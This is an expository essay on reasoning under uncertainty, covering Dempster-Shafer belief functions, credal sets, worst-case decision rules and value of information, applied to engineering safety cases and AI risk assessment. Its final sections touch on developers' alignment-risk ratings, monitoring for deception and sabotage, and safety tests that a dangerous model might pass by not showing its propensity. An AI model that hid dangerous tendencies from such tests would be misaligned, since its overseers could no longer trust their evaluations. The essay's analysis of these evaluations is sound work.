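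Another reply is that the doctors contradict each other so strongly that at least one must be wrong, and the rule should allow for that. *Zadeh Example*, a guide to a software package for such calculations, models the case as a small network of beliefs and applies Dempster's rule to it. This gives the same result as the *disjunctive rule*, which assumes only that at least one source is right. "Meningitis or concussion" gets a weight of 0.99 × 0.99, or 98%, which is not divided between the two. The tumour has a belief of 0.01% and a plausibility of 2%. This result is more useful to a doctor choosing the next examination than that of Yager's rule, which moves all of the conflict to ignorance and so gives every diagnosis a plausibility of at least 99.99%.

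Dubois and Prade object to treating old and new evidence alike. They propose conditioning the old evidence on each set in the new evidence, then averaging the results using the new weights. In the case of Zadeh's doctors, this method would give no answer, because the second doctor puts weight on concussion, which the first has excluded. An analyst would probably be better off with no answer than with the conclusion from Dempster's rule that the patient certainly has a tumour.

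A low level of conflict is not the only thing to check. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST Benchmark Problem* (2024) describes a pattern, which the researcher Jean Dezert worked out, in which Dempster's rule ignores one of two equally reliable sources. Suppose one doctor puts 0.9 on meningitis and 0.1 on "meningitis or concussion", while the other puts 0.7 on a tumour, 0.2 on "meningitis or concussion" and 0.1 on all three diagnoses together. The rule returns the first doctor's weights exactly. This is again because of a zero, since the first doctor has excluded a tumour and the second has no evidence for choosing between the two remaining diagnoses. The result is correct if the exclusion came from a reliable scan, but if it was just the first doctor's opinion, the rule has discarded a serious warning.

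### Experts who have read the same papers

Two experts on AI risk have usually read many of the same articles. Lohn recommends *logarithmic pooling* for such cases, which averages the experts' opinions instead of adding up their evidence. With equal weights, the analyst takes the square root of the product of the two C values, does the same for N and I, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The triplets [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7] pool to [0.052, 0.248, 0.7]. Dempster's rule gave a belief of 0.078, higher than either expert's, because it treats their evidence as independent. Logarithmic pooling of two identical opinions gives the same opinion back, so a second report of the same test would have no effect.

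Logarithmic pooling has an advantage over ordinary averaging, called *external Bayesianity*. If everyone interprets new evidence in the same way, the result is the same whether the experts update before or after the analyst pools their probabilities. Suppose the sceptics put the risk at 0.001 and the concerned group at 0.25, and an alarm occurs that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Averaging and then updating gives 59%, while updating and then averaging gives 39%. Logarithmic pooling gives 15% in either order. Lohn describes the property as independence from the order in which one combines the experts, but equal-weight averaging also passes his test, which checks whether pairing each of two experts with a third and then combining the results gives the same answer as pairing the two with each other and then adding the third.

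Applied to triplets, however, the method can fail worse than Dempster's rule. Suppose one expert holds [0.15, 0, 0.85] and another [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The first has no evidence against a catastrophe and the second has no ignorance, so N and I are both zero in the pooled result. Rescaling then gives C a value of 1, making a catastrophe certain, although neither expert's belief was above 0.2 and Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.23. An analyst who pools triplets this way therefore has to check for zeros first.

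Choosing between pooling and Dempster's rule also assumes that the experts share either all of their evidence or none of it. If they share half, neither method is right, and the triplets do not show which half they share.

### When belief and plausibility are bounds

A belief of 0.02 and a plausibility of 0.38 can be read as a range of probabilities from 2% to 38% when they come from a single body of evidence, such as the half-seen die. This reading can also be correct for several sources, if they do not conflict. Suppose the first expert's reasons have a 15% chance of being conclusive and the second's have a 20% chance. If the two are independent, at least one is conclusive with probability 0.32, so the probability of a catastrophe is at least 32%. Without independence, the analyst can be sure only that it is at least 20%, the larger of the two chances.

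For the safety test, by contrast, the 38% plausibility that Dempster's rule gave is not an upper bound. Suppose 1,490 of 2,000 AI systems are dangerous, the most that a plausibility of 0.745 allows. If the test is sound for a random half of the 2,000 and passes everything in the other half, it passes all 510 safe systems and 745 of the dangerous ones, so 59% of the systems that pass are dangerous.

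The rule goes wrong because a pass is also evidence about the test. Before anyone ran it, the test had a 50% chance of being sound. But a sound test would have failed most of these systems, so the test was sound for only 255 of the 1,255 that passed, or 20%. The triplet [0, 0.5, 0.5] keeps the chance at 50%. Applying the generalized Bayes rule to the range from 4.5% to 74.5% gives a range from 2.3% to 59%. The lower end of this new range matches Dempster's belief, but the upper end is much higher than Dempster's plausibility. The conflict in this example was only about 0.02, so low conflict does not guarantee that the bounds are reliable.

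When no ignorance is left, belief and plausibility are equal. Their shared value is an ordinary probability if the evidence is independent and 50% was a reasonable starting point. Few people would accept 50% as neutral for a catastrophe that would end civilisation.

Lohn takes the warning against reading the numbers as bounds from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In a 1990 paper, Pearl argued that belief functions are poor at representing incomplete knowledge, especially if-then rules, and that updating them can give results nobody should act on. Reasoning by cases shows the problem. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure of a rule that a pump will hold in hot weather and, independently, 90% sure of a rule that it will hold in cold weather. She represents each rule by putting a weight of 0.9 on the outcomes it allows and 0.1 on ignorance. If she learns that tomorrow will be hot, or that it will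 be cold, her belief that the pump will hold is 0.9. But before she hears the forecast, Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because she needs both rules to conclude that the pump will hold. Her range narrows from 0.81–1 to 0.9–1 whatever the forecast, which is an example of contraction.

In a passage that Lohn quotes, Pearl wrote that belief and plausibility "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered", but he objected to the methods for turning that description into a state of belief that can support decisions. Lohn concedes that the paradoxes and the varying results are an important shortcoming, but says that his main aim is to conceptualise and communicate risk better, not just to measure it. He has a good case there, because a policymaker learns something from hearing that an expert has little evidence either way, and can use it without combining any triplets.

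### Use in safety cases

Engineers have tried to use these calculations to make decisions. A *safety case*, or assurance case, is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with test results and other evidence supporting a tree of claims. Several groups have proposed weighting the evidence and combining the weights step by step up to the main claim. Many use Audun Jøsang's triangle of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which represents the same three numbers as Lohn's triplets. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) still lists Dempster-Shafer belief functions among the available quantitative methods.

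Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such techniques for NASA, six of which used Dempster-Shafer theory or a close relative. For nine of the twelve, they found examples with implausible results. One Dempster-Shafer method assumes that pieces of evidence are independent, though its proposers had acknowledged that safety arguments often violate this assumption. In a counterexample to that method, 19 of 20 supporting claims have high confidence and one has very low confidence, yet the calculation gives the main claim high confidence. If the weak claim concerns an uncontrolled hazard, the system is dangerous however good the other 19 are.

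The evidence in favour was thin. One experiment compared a Dempster-Shafer method's results with the judgements of 31 master's students on short arguments. The two differed by about one step or less on a five-point scale, roughly as much as the students' judgements changed when they assessed the same argument again. This is encouraging, but the researchers had used the same data to set the method's parameters, and agreement with the students does not show that either the method or the students were right.

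Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, conclude that Dempster-Shafer methods add no value to their own framework, Assurance 2.0. They argue that such methods try to check an argument's logic, weigh objections to it and measure its strength all at once. In their framework, reviewers settle the logic and objections first, so an argument with one very weak claim would never reach the calculation. They have a competing method to promote, but Lohn's own example is consistent with their criticism that there are too many combination rules and no settled way to choose among them. Daniel, in *Several Notes on Belief Combination*, lists source independence, source reliability and conflict between sources among the points that users frequently misunderstand.

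Independence matters much more in some parts of a safety case than in others. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a seven-part fragment of an argument about AI-assisted cyberattacks, in which every part had to be true. They found that 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each part. This result hardly depends on independence. Multiplying the seven confidences, which assumes independence, gives 95.2%, while adding up the seven doubts of 0.7% gives a minimum of 95.1% under any dependence. By contrast, if two tests support the same claim and each has a 1% chance of being worthless, the chance that both are worthless is 0.01% if they are independent and up to 1% if they are not. The hundredfold gain from a second test therefore depends entirely on assuming independence, which the test results cannot confirm.

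Practitioners seem unconvinced. In a set of interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of quantitative confidence methods and one had a positive view. At most two named Dempster-Shafer theory as a way to gain confidence in a safety case. The time required may also put them off. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) estimate that a Dempster-Shafer method would take 26 hours for an argument with about 350 parts, compared with 14 hours for a method based on Bayesian networks and 13 for their own method, Certus. These figures come from a model with assumed times, such as five minutes for each judgement about a piece of evidence, not from timing people at work. Even if they are right, 26 hours is little time to spend on a decision about a catastrophic risk. But the estimate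 doesn't include the hard part, which is finding out which pieces of evidence could be wrong for the same reason.

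## A regulator who decides by the worst case

Whichever rule produces a range, somebody eventually has to act on it. Someone with a single probability can choose the option with the highest expected value. With a credal set, each option has a range of expected values, and the ranges often overlap. *Gamma-maximin* compares only their lower ends, and recommends the option whose worst expected value is highest:

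$$\max_a\;\inf_{P\in\Pi}\;E_P[U(a)],$$

where U(a) is the payoff of option a. The name comes from the letter Γ, which statisticians use for a set of priors. Gilboa and Schmeidler, the economists who also studied maximum-likelihood updating, derived the rule from axioms about preferences in 1989. It fits the common choices with Ellsberg's urn. In the worst case, a bet on red wins with probability 1/3 and a bet on blue with probability 0, while a bet on "not red" wins with probability 2/3 and a bet on "not blue" with probability 1/3.

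Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, thinks the worst-case rule suits a payer or regulator who needs a conclusion that holds under every distribution the evidence leaves open. He warns that it can be too conservative when the set of distributions is broad. One way to limit the pessimism is to shrink the set first. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, use the cutoff from Cattaneo's soft rule to drop distributions that fit similar training examples too poorly. How much pessimism remains depends on this cutoff. Their method then makes the prediction with the lowest worst-case expected loss, counting only the part of each loss above a threshold. They report that it reliably avoided catastrophic decisions with only a small drop in average performance.

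### One product, four rules

Suppose a regulator has to approve or refuse products with the same figures as the valves: 10% have a dangerous hazard, 90% pass a safety test, and nobody knows how the two are connected. In units of 100 euros, approving a safe product is worth 1, approving a hazardous one is worth −8.5, and refusing is worth 0. If a product has a probability h of being hazardous, approving it is worth

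$$(1-h)-8.5h=1-9.5h,$$

which is positive as long as h is below 2/19, or about 10.5%.

Before the test, h is exactly 10% and approval is worth 0.05. After a pass, h ranges from 0 to 1/9, so approval is worth between −0.06 and 1. After a failure, h ranges from 0 to 1, so approval is worth between −8.5 and 1. A regulator who follows Gamma-maximin therefore approves the product if there is no test and refuses it after either result.

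Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares Gamma-maximin with several other rules, including two that often leave more than one option open:

- *E-admissibility*, which Levi proposed, permits any option that has the highest expected value under at least one member of the credal set.
- *Maximality*, which Walley favoured, permits any option unless some other option has a higher expected value under every member.

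*Minimax regret* usually selects a single option. It measures how far each option falls short of the best one under each member of the set, and selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. After a pass, the largest shortfall is 0.06 for approving and 1 for refusing. After a failure, it is 8.5 for approving and 1 for refusing.

| Rule | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | refuse | refuse |
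| Minimax regret | approve | refuse |
| E-admissibility | either | either |
| Maximality | either | either |

E-admissibility and maximality always agree when there are only two options, but they can disagree when there are three. Suppose the regulator can also grant a trial licence, worth 0.05 if the product is safe and −0.95 if it is hazardous. After a failure, the trial licence is better than refusal if h is close to 0, and better than full approval if h is close to 1. Neither of the other options beats it under every member, so maximality permits it. E-admissibility rules it out because it is never the best of the three. Approval is better when h is below 10.5%, and refusal is better when h is above that.

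This difference disappears if the regulator can use lotteries. Approving with probability 10% and otherwise refusing does better than the trial licence at every h. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show that, even with lotteries, comparing options in pairs can go wrong if the credal set is not closed, meaning that it leaves out some of its end points. E-admissibility does not have this weakness.

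Minimax regret gives the most natural answers in the table, but adding an option the regulator won't take can change them. Suppose that after a pass she could instead place a bet that costs 2 if the product is safe and pays 34 if it is hazardous. Her largest regret is now 2.06 for approving, 2 for refusing and 3 for betting. She therefore refuses a product she would have approved if nobody had offered the bet.

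### Paying not to see the result

Before the test, the regulator can work out what she will do after it and compare the plans open to her. Let t again be the share of products that are hazardous and still pass, which can range from 0 to 0.1.

| Plan | Expected value | Worst value |
|---|---|---|
| Approve regardless | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Approve only after a pass | 0.9 − 9.5t | −0.05 |
| Approve only after a failure | 9.5t − 0.85 | −0.85 |
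| Refuse regardless | 0 | 0 |

Before the regulator sees the test result, her worst-case rule favors approving whatever the result, which guarantees her 0.05. Randomizing over plans cannot guarantee more, because the test may be useless (t = 0.09), and then no plan is worth more than 0.05. But once she sees the result, the worst-case value of approval is −0.06 after a pass and −8.5 after a failure, so she refuses either way and gets 0. She would therefore give up as much as 0.05 to avoid seeing the result.

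This is a more serious fault than excessive caution. Approving regardless of the result is worth 0.05 under every member of the credal set. A regulator who refuses after either result does worse under every member, including the most pessimistic.

The conflict doesn't depend on the loss being exactly 8.5. If the loss from a hazardous product is below 8, she approves after a pass but still refuses after a failure, although the best plan is still to approve whatever the result. If the test fails only safe products, those refusals leave her 0.1 worse off. The conflict disappears only when the loss exceeds 9, because she then refuses before the test as well.

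A little evidence about the test can also remove it. Suppose engineers can show that a product that fails has at least a 10.5% chance of being hazardous, barely above the average of 10%. Approving only products that pass is then at least as good as approving regardless of the result, and the regulator will follow this plan once the result is known. If the engineers can show that at least half of the hazardous products fail, the plan guarantees 0.425.

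### Blaming the decision rule

Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 2004 that this behaviour counts against Gamma-maximin and in favour of E-admissibility. A regulator who follows E-admissibility may approve after either result, so she can carry out the best plan and has no need to avoid the test.

However, E-admissibility also lets her refuse after both results. Refusing after a pass is best if t is above 0.0947, and refusing after a failure is best if t is below 0.0895. No single t satisfies both conditions, but a regulator who checks each decision separately will not notice this and can lose the same 0.05 that Gamma-maximin makes her lose. She can avoid the loss by using one member of the credal set for both decisions, but she is then acting on a single distribution.

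Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, accept this difference between permission and obligation as a partial solution. They show that Good's theorem on the value of free evidence does not hold for imprecise probabilities under the plausible existing decision rules. They therefore prefer rules that merely permit a person to avoid free evidence over rules that require avoiding it. This is a small improvement for the regulator, who still needs a further reason to choose the good plan over the bad one.

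Minimax regret does better here, at least if she can't decide by lottery. Of the four plans, approving only after a pass has the smallest maximum regret, 0.15, and she will follow that plan whichever result she sees. The drawback is that her choice can depend on options she doesn't use.

### When does the adversary choose?

Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, trace the conflict to a difference between two games. In both, an imaginary bookie chooses a distribution from the credal set to try to make the decision-maker lose. If the bookie has to choose before the test result, the decision-maker does best to follow the plan she would make in advance. If he can wait for the result, she should condition every distribution in the set on it and then apply the worst-case rule.

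If the bookie must choose t before seeing the test result, approving whatever the result earns the regulator 0.05 for any t. If he can choose afterwards, he can pick the perverse test after a pass and the perfect test after a failure, so the regulator should refuse. Grünwald and Halpern point out that the bookie, as well as the regulator, gains information from the result.

The early choice describes a real test better, because an ultrasound machine's error rates do not change when the result appears on the screen. The late bookie needs one test to be both perfect and perverse, so he resembles the guards in the prisoners' puzzle who could not exist.

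Grünwald and Halpern also show that the best plan can ignore the evidence if, for every probability of the hazard that the credal set allows, the set includes a distribution with that probability in which the result is independent of the hazard. In their simplest example, an event has a probability of 2/3, and its connection with an observation is unknown. The best plan made in advance is to predict the event whatever is observed, which is wrong a third of the time. Conditioning on either value of the observation widens the event's probability range to 0 to 1. Under the worst-case rule, the best choice is then to predict by coin toss, which is wrong half the time.

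The best advance plan is always a best response to one distribution, which belongs to the credal set if the set includes all weighted averages of its members. For the regulator, this distribution has t between 0.0895 and 0.0947. By approving regardless of the test result, she acts as if she were sure that the test is almost useless, though she never believed this.

Planning and conditioning can also agree. In the Monty Hall problem, the best plan is to switch doors. The worst-case rule also permits switching after conditioning, because switching and choosing between the two closed doors at random then have the same worst case, a 1/2 chance of losing. Grünwald and Halpern say that conditioning would instead have the contestant choose at random.

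They then consider *calibration*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. A credal set is calibrated if, among all the products for which the regulator reports a given range, the true share that are hazardous lies within that range. Conditioning meets this standard, but so does reporting 10% after every test result, because 10% of all products are hazardous. The regulator therefore can't use calibration to decide whether to use the test.

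The argument for refusing approval after a failed test is strongest when the regulator has only one product to judge. Suppose a regulator approves 1,000 products regardless of their results. If the test is perfect, she gains 900 on the ones that pass and loses 850 on the ones that fail. A regulator who handles thousands of products actually receives the 900. But a regulator with a single failed product gains nothing from passes that did not happen, and if the test is perfect, the product she approves is certain to be hazardous. Advance planning seems right for the regulator with thousands of products, but whether it is right for the regulator with one depends on whether payoffs in outcomes that did not occur should still count.

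A regulator may also face a real opponent, since companies know more about their products than she does. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when she can use test results alone to design licences that are profitable only for providers of AI models that comply with a requirement. They prove that this is possible exactly when the distributions of results that break the requirement form a closed set that contains all its weighted averages. A requirement of more than 60% accuracy on each of two tasks fails this condition. A model that scores 90% and 50% breaks the requirement, and so does one that scores 50% and 90%. But a provider who answers each query with one of these two models, chosen at random, scores 70% on both tasks and so meets the requirement without improving either model.

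### What is the test worth?

Iskandar distinguishes two measures of the value of information that are easy to confuse. An analyst can calculate the ordinary value of information under each member of the credal set, which gives a range. Or she can choose a decision rule, such as Gamma-maximin, and calculate how much the information raises the value that the rule guarantees. For the regulator's test, the ordinary value is 0.85 if the test is perfect, 0 if it is useless and 0.05 if it is perverse, so the range is 0 to 0.85. The Gamma-maximin value is 0, because approving without a test guarantees 0.05 and the best plan with the test guarantees no more.

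Iskandar proves that the Gamma-maximin value of a test cannot be negative if the available plans include those that ignore the result. The decision-maker can still plan to take any action that was open before the test, whatever the result, and the action's worst value is the same. The value can be negative if she has to respond to the evidence. If the law requires the regulator to approve what passes and refuse what fails, this plan guarantees only −0.05, so the test is worth −0.1 to her.

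He adds that the value is not negative for people who use these calculations to set research priorities, because they are always free not to act on inconclusive evidence. But that freedom is not enough to rule out a negative value. The regulator is free to approve a product after a failure, but Gamma-maximin then requires her to refuse. The test is worth zero to someone who fixes a plan in advance and keeps to it, but −0.05 to someone who decides again after the result.

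A similar condition appears in economics. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, cites a 2016 proof by Li and Zhou that more informative experiments are better for almost everyone who dislikes uncertainty, provided they can commit to their actions in advance. The experiments in that literature have known error rates, so commitment matters even when the test can be trusted. Whitmeyer's own result concerns people who have a single prior and distort the correct Bayesian answer in some fixed way. Among their possible updating rules, only Bayes' rule ensures that more information never hurts them and that any strict increase in information sometimes helps.

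Gamma-maximin can also assign no value to good information. After a failure, a perfect inspection would let the regulator approve the product if it is safe, and gain 1. But under one distribution in her credal set, the product is certain to be hazardous and the inspection gains her nothing. Her guaranteed gain is therefore 0, so she would value the inspection at 0. After a pass, she would value the same inspection at 0.89.

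In other cases, information is worth more under the rule than under any single probability in the set. Iskandar describes two options and two states. Each option pays 1 in one state and −1 in the other, and nothing is known about which state holds. Under any single probability, learning the state is worth between 0 and 1. Under Gamma-maximin it is worth 2, because the guaranteed payoff rises from −1 to 1. Part of this value comes from a ban on lotteries. Someone who may toss a coin to choose between the options already has a guaranteed expected payoff of 0, so the information is worth 1 to her.

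Iskandar's main example compares standard care for the side effects of chemotherapy with a drug that reduces them. Combining three estimates of the drug's effect, two of the baseline risk and two of hospital mortality gives twelve distributions. Under his reference distribution, the drug is better by about £150 per patient and perfect information is worth about £329. Over the credal set, the value of perfect information ranges from £84 to £514, and the Gamma-maximin value is £189. The drug is better on the trial evidence alone, but standard care is better under a more conservative estimate of the drug's effect.

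If the research cost £250 per patient, an analyst with only the reference distribution would recommend it, but the credal set doesn't settle whether it is worth doing. The upper end of £514 also depends on including weighted averages of the twelve distributions in the set, as Levi requires. It comes from an average of two of them under which the treatments are equally good, which is when information helps most. None of the twelve alone gives more than £349, so including the averages raises the upper end by almost half.

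### Enlarging the credal set

In 2003, the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed a way to make plans and actions agree for people who choose by the worst case. Their method changes the credal set but keeps the decision rule. The regulator takes all the probabilities the set allows for a pass, for a hazard after a pass, and for a hazard after a failure, and combines them in every possible way. Grünwald and Halpern describe the same construction.

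Economists call the enlarged set *rectangular*. Let x be the probability of a hazard after a pass and y the probability after a failure. In the original set, the pairs (x, y) lie on the line y = 1 − 9x, so one can be high only if the other is low. In the enlarged set, x can take any value from 0 to 1/9 and y any value from 0 to 1, so the pairs fill a rectangle. The probability of a hazard before the test is 0.9x + 0.1y, which ranges from 0 to 0.2 in the enlarged set.

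Approving regardless of the test result then has a worst value of 1 − 9.5 × 0.2 = −0.9, and refusing regardless becomes the best plan. The regulator refuses before the test and after either result. Grünwald and Halpern prove that whenever a credal set already contains all such combinations, some plan is optimal both in advance and after the result.

With the enlarged set, the regulator gives up her knowledge that 100 out of 1,000 products are hazardous. The set allows for 200, with 100 among those that pass and 100 among those that fail. Her range also depends on which test someone has planned. If 99% of products passed, it would be 9% to 11%. With no test planned, it would be exactly 10% and she would approve, but planning the original test would make her refuse, even before anyone had run it.

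For some evidence, the rectangular set is correct from the start. Suppose one laboratory has studied products that pass, another has studied products that fail, and each reports a range. If nobody knows the overall share of hazardous products, every combination of values from the two ranges is possible, so using the rectangular set loses no information. Enlarging the set does harm only when the regulator has evidence that links the two groups, as the 10% does here.

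### Keeping account of what did not happen

Another approach keeps the credal set and the best plan unchanged and changes the update. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* from 2020 as a theory of agents in a world too complex for any of their models to be exactly right. An infra-Bayesian agent chooses by the worst case, but when it updates, it keeps track of what it stood to gain or lose in the outcomes that the evidence has ruled out.

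Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give a version for problems with finitely many outcomes. Each member of the set consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b. It assigns a payoff f the value

$$\lambda E_\mu[f]+b.$$

At the start, λ is 1 and b is 0. When the agent observes an event L, it keeps only the part of μ inside L, and adds to b the expected payoff from everything outside L:

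$$b\;\longrightarrow\;b+\lambda E_\mu[(1-L)\,f],$$

where L counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A final rescaling treats all members alike, so it does not affect which option has the best worst case. If there is only one member, the result is the same as under Bayes' rule.

Suppose the regulator has planned to approve regardless, and the product fails. For each t, the offset is what she would have expected to gain from approving products that pass:

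| | Perfect test (t = 0) | Useless test (t = 0.09) | Perverse test (t = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset from passes | 0.90 | 0.045 | −0.05 |
| Gain from approving now | −0.85 | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| Total if she approves | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total if she refuses | 0.90 | 0.045 | −0.05 |

Approving has a worst total of 0.05 and refusing has a worst total of −0.05, so she approves, as planned. Under ordinary conditioning, she would have kept only the second row, rescaled by the probability of a failure, and would have refused because of its worst entry.

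The offset depends on what she would have done after a pass. If she had planned to refuse after a pass, the offset would be zero for every t. Approving after a failure would then have a worst total of −0.85, so she would refuse. The update therefore protects a plan once she has one, but she still has to choose the plan as a whole. It also doesn't resolve the objection about a single failed product, because the 0.90 in the table comes from passes that did not happen.

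Aryal and colleagues built learning agents on this principle and compared them with Bayesian ones. In one experiment, an agent repeatedly chose between two levers. The chance of a reward could change at every step, between 30% and 70% for one lever and between 40% and 80% for the other. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second lever, which guarantees at least a 40% chance of a reward. Its worst-case regret was lower than the Bayesian agents', but their priors were concentrated on a single corner of the possible values. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second lever.

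Another experiment used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a box only if it expects the agent not to take a second box. The infra-Bayesian agent chose optimally at every level of predictor accuracy. But it was given the payoffs and the accuracy at the start and had nothing to learn, so the experiment provides little evidence about updating.

The most informative experiment had a trap. One lever paid off 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent did not know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better lever also had a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which lever was better, but gave no probability to the world being risky. The table shows the results for agents that always chose the lever that looked best:

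| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 610 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior, and far better than one whose prior was badly wrong. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent. Each pull of the worse lever adds 0.4 to regret on average, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls.

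Whether this caution reduces average regret depends on how likely the risky worlds are, which the infra-Bayesian agent does not estimate. An agent that keeps pulling the trapped lever in a risky world has a regret of about 960. If one world in a hundred is risky, the trap adds about 10 to the Bayesian agent's average regret, and the infra-Bayesian agent's caution adds roughly four times as much regret as it prevents. If one world in ten is risky, the trap adds about 96, and the caution adds much less regret than it prevents.

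These experiments test worst-case choice more than they test the new update. Aryal and colleagues compared their agent only with Bayesian agents, not with an agent that conditions every member of its set in the ordinary way and then applies Gamma-maximin, as the regulator does. They also left problems that require a plan over several steps to future work.

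## An AI model before and after its safety tests

The regulator knew that exactly 10% of her products were hazardous, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI models. Before testing a new model, a developer can draw on experience with earlier models and some understanding of how training goes wrong, but these still leave a wide range of risk estimates. The detection rates of the developer's safety tests are also uncertain.

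Anthropic publishes a *system card* with each of its new Claude models, a report on the model's abilities and test results. Each card rates the model's *alignment risk*, roughly the risk that the model contributes to serious harm by acting in ways its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, rates this risk "very low". Anthropic's main reasons are that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than an earlier model with the same rating, and that its behaviour in tests is no more worrying. Automated monitoring also found no openly malicious acts and no long-running deception. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, rates the risk "low".

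Anthropic had already raised the rating in its risk report of August 2026, after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, so the new model's test results were not the reason for the change. Anthropic says that the higher rating reflects increased uncertainty, and that its arguments probably still supported a lower one. The Axios report *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also attributed the new rating to increased uncertainty, though its headline was about rising risks.

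A range can show that an assessor has become less certain about the risk without implying that the models have become more dangerous. Suppose her range was 0.1% to 1%, and after the incidents she widens it to 0.1% to 5%. Her best guess may not have changed. If she can publish only one word, she must either keep the old one, which hides her new doubts, or choose a higher one, which suggests the models have become more dangerous. Lohn's triplets, which list ignorance separately, would also avoid this problem.

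Anthropic attaches no probabilities to the ratings in either card, not even lower and upper ones. It has sometimes qualified a rating in words instead. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April, rated it "very low, but higher than for previous models". Readers can tell that the risk has risen, but not whether by a tenth or tenfold. Verbal ratings also make mistakes hard to notice. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of another system card, which had given the alignment risk as "low" when the body gave it as "very low".

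### Objections to putting a number on the risk

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a serious case for using words in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a probability can come from the frequency of similar past events, from a well-tested theory, or from somebody's judgement. An insurer can count past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path. There are no similar past events and no such theory for human extinction caused by AI, so only judgement is left. They don't think a government should base policy on judgement alone.

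They add that forecasters cannot earn trust for such estimates by doing well on ordinary questions. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a probability of 1%, when the true figure is 0.01%. There is a 99% chance that none happens, but there would still be a 37% chance of that if 1% were correct. So a record without disasters is weak evidence about whether her estimates were a hundred times too high.

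Much of their objection to estimates of the probability of extinction also applies to the result of a test on one model. Reporting a range answers only part of the objection. A range shows that the experts disagree, but somebody also chose its two ends, and 1% to 30% may have no better basis than a single estimate of 10%.

A better reply is that test results can be useful to people who don't agree on a starting probability. Write h for the starting probability that a model has a dangerous propensity, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds of "dangerous" against "safe" as

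$$\text{after a pass: }\ \frac{h}{1-h}\times\frac{1-d}{1-f},\qquad\qquad \text{after an alarm: }\ \frac{h}{1-h}\times\frac{d}{f}.$$

The second factor in each product depends only on the test. If a test detects between 50% and 90% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 5% of safe ones, a pass divides the odds by between 1.9 and 9.5, and an alarm multiplies them by between 10 and 18. These factors are the same whether someone starts at one in a million or one in three. A developer could therefore publish d and f, or ranges for them, without giving a probability of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much weaker for these rates, because testers can run the test on models with known faults and count how many it catches.

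### One test with an unknown detection rate

The following example is illustrative. None of its numbers come from a developer.

Before the test, experts put the probability that a model has a dangerous propensity between 0.01 and 0.3. The test raises a false alarm for 5% of safe models. Its detection rate could be anything from 0 to 0.9, because nobody knows whether a dangerous model would show the propensity during the test. The credal set contains every combination of a starting probability and a detection rate within these limits.

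Under the generalized Bayes rule, the highest probability that a model is dangerous after it passes comes from combining the most pessimistic expert's estimate with a test that detects no dangerous models. Out of 1,000 models, 300 are dangerous and all of them pass, along with 665 of the 700 safe ones, so 300/965, or 31.1%, of the models that pass are dangerous. The lowest probability comes from the most optimistic expert's estimate and the best test. Only 10 models in 1,000 are dangerous and one of them passes, along with about 940 safe ones, so about 0.1% of the models that pass are dangerous.

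After an alarm, the probability that the model is dangerous is highest with the most pessimistic expert's estimate and the best test. That test flags 270 dangerous models and 35 safe ones, so the probability is 270/305, or 88.5%. The lowest probability is 0, which comes from a test that never detects dangerous models and so flags only safe ones.

So the range widens from 0.01 to 0.3 before the test to 0.001 to 0.311 after a pass, or 0 to 0.885 after an alarm. This is dilation, and as with the valves, the range widens far more after an alarm.

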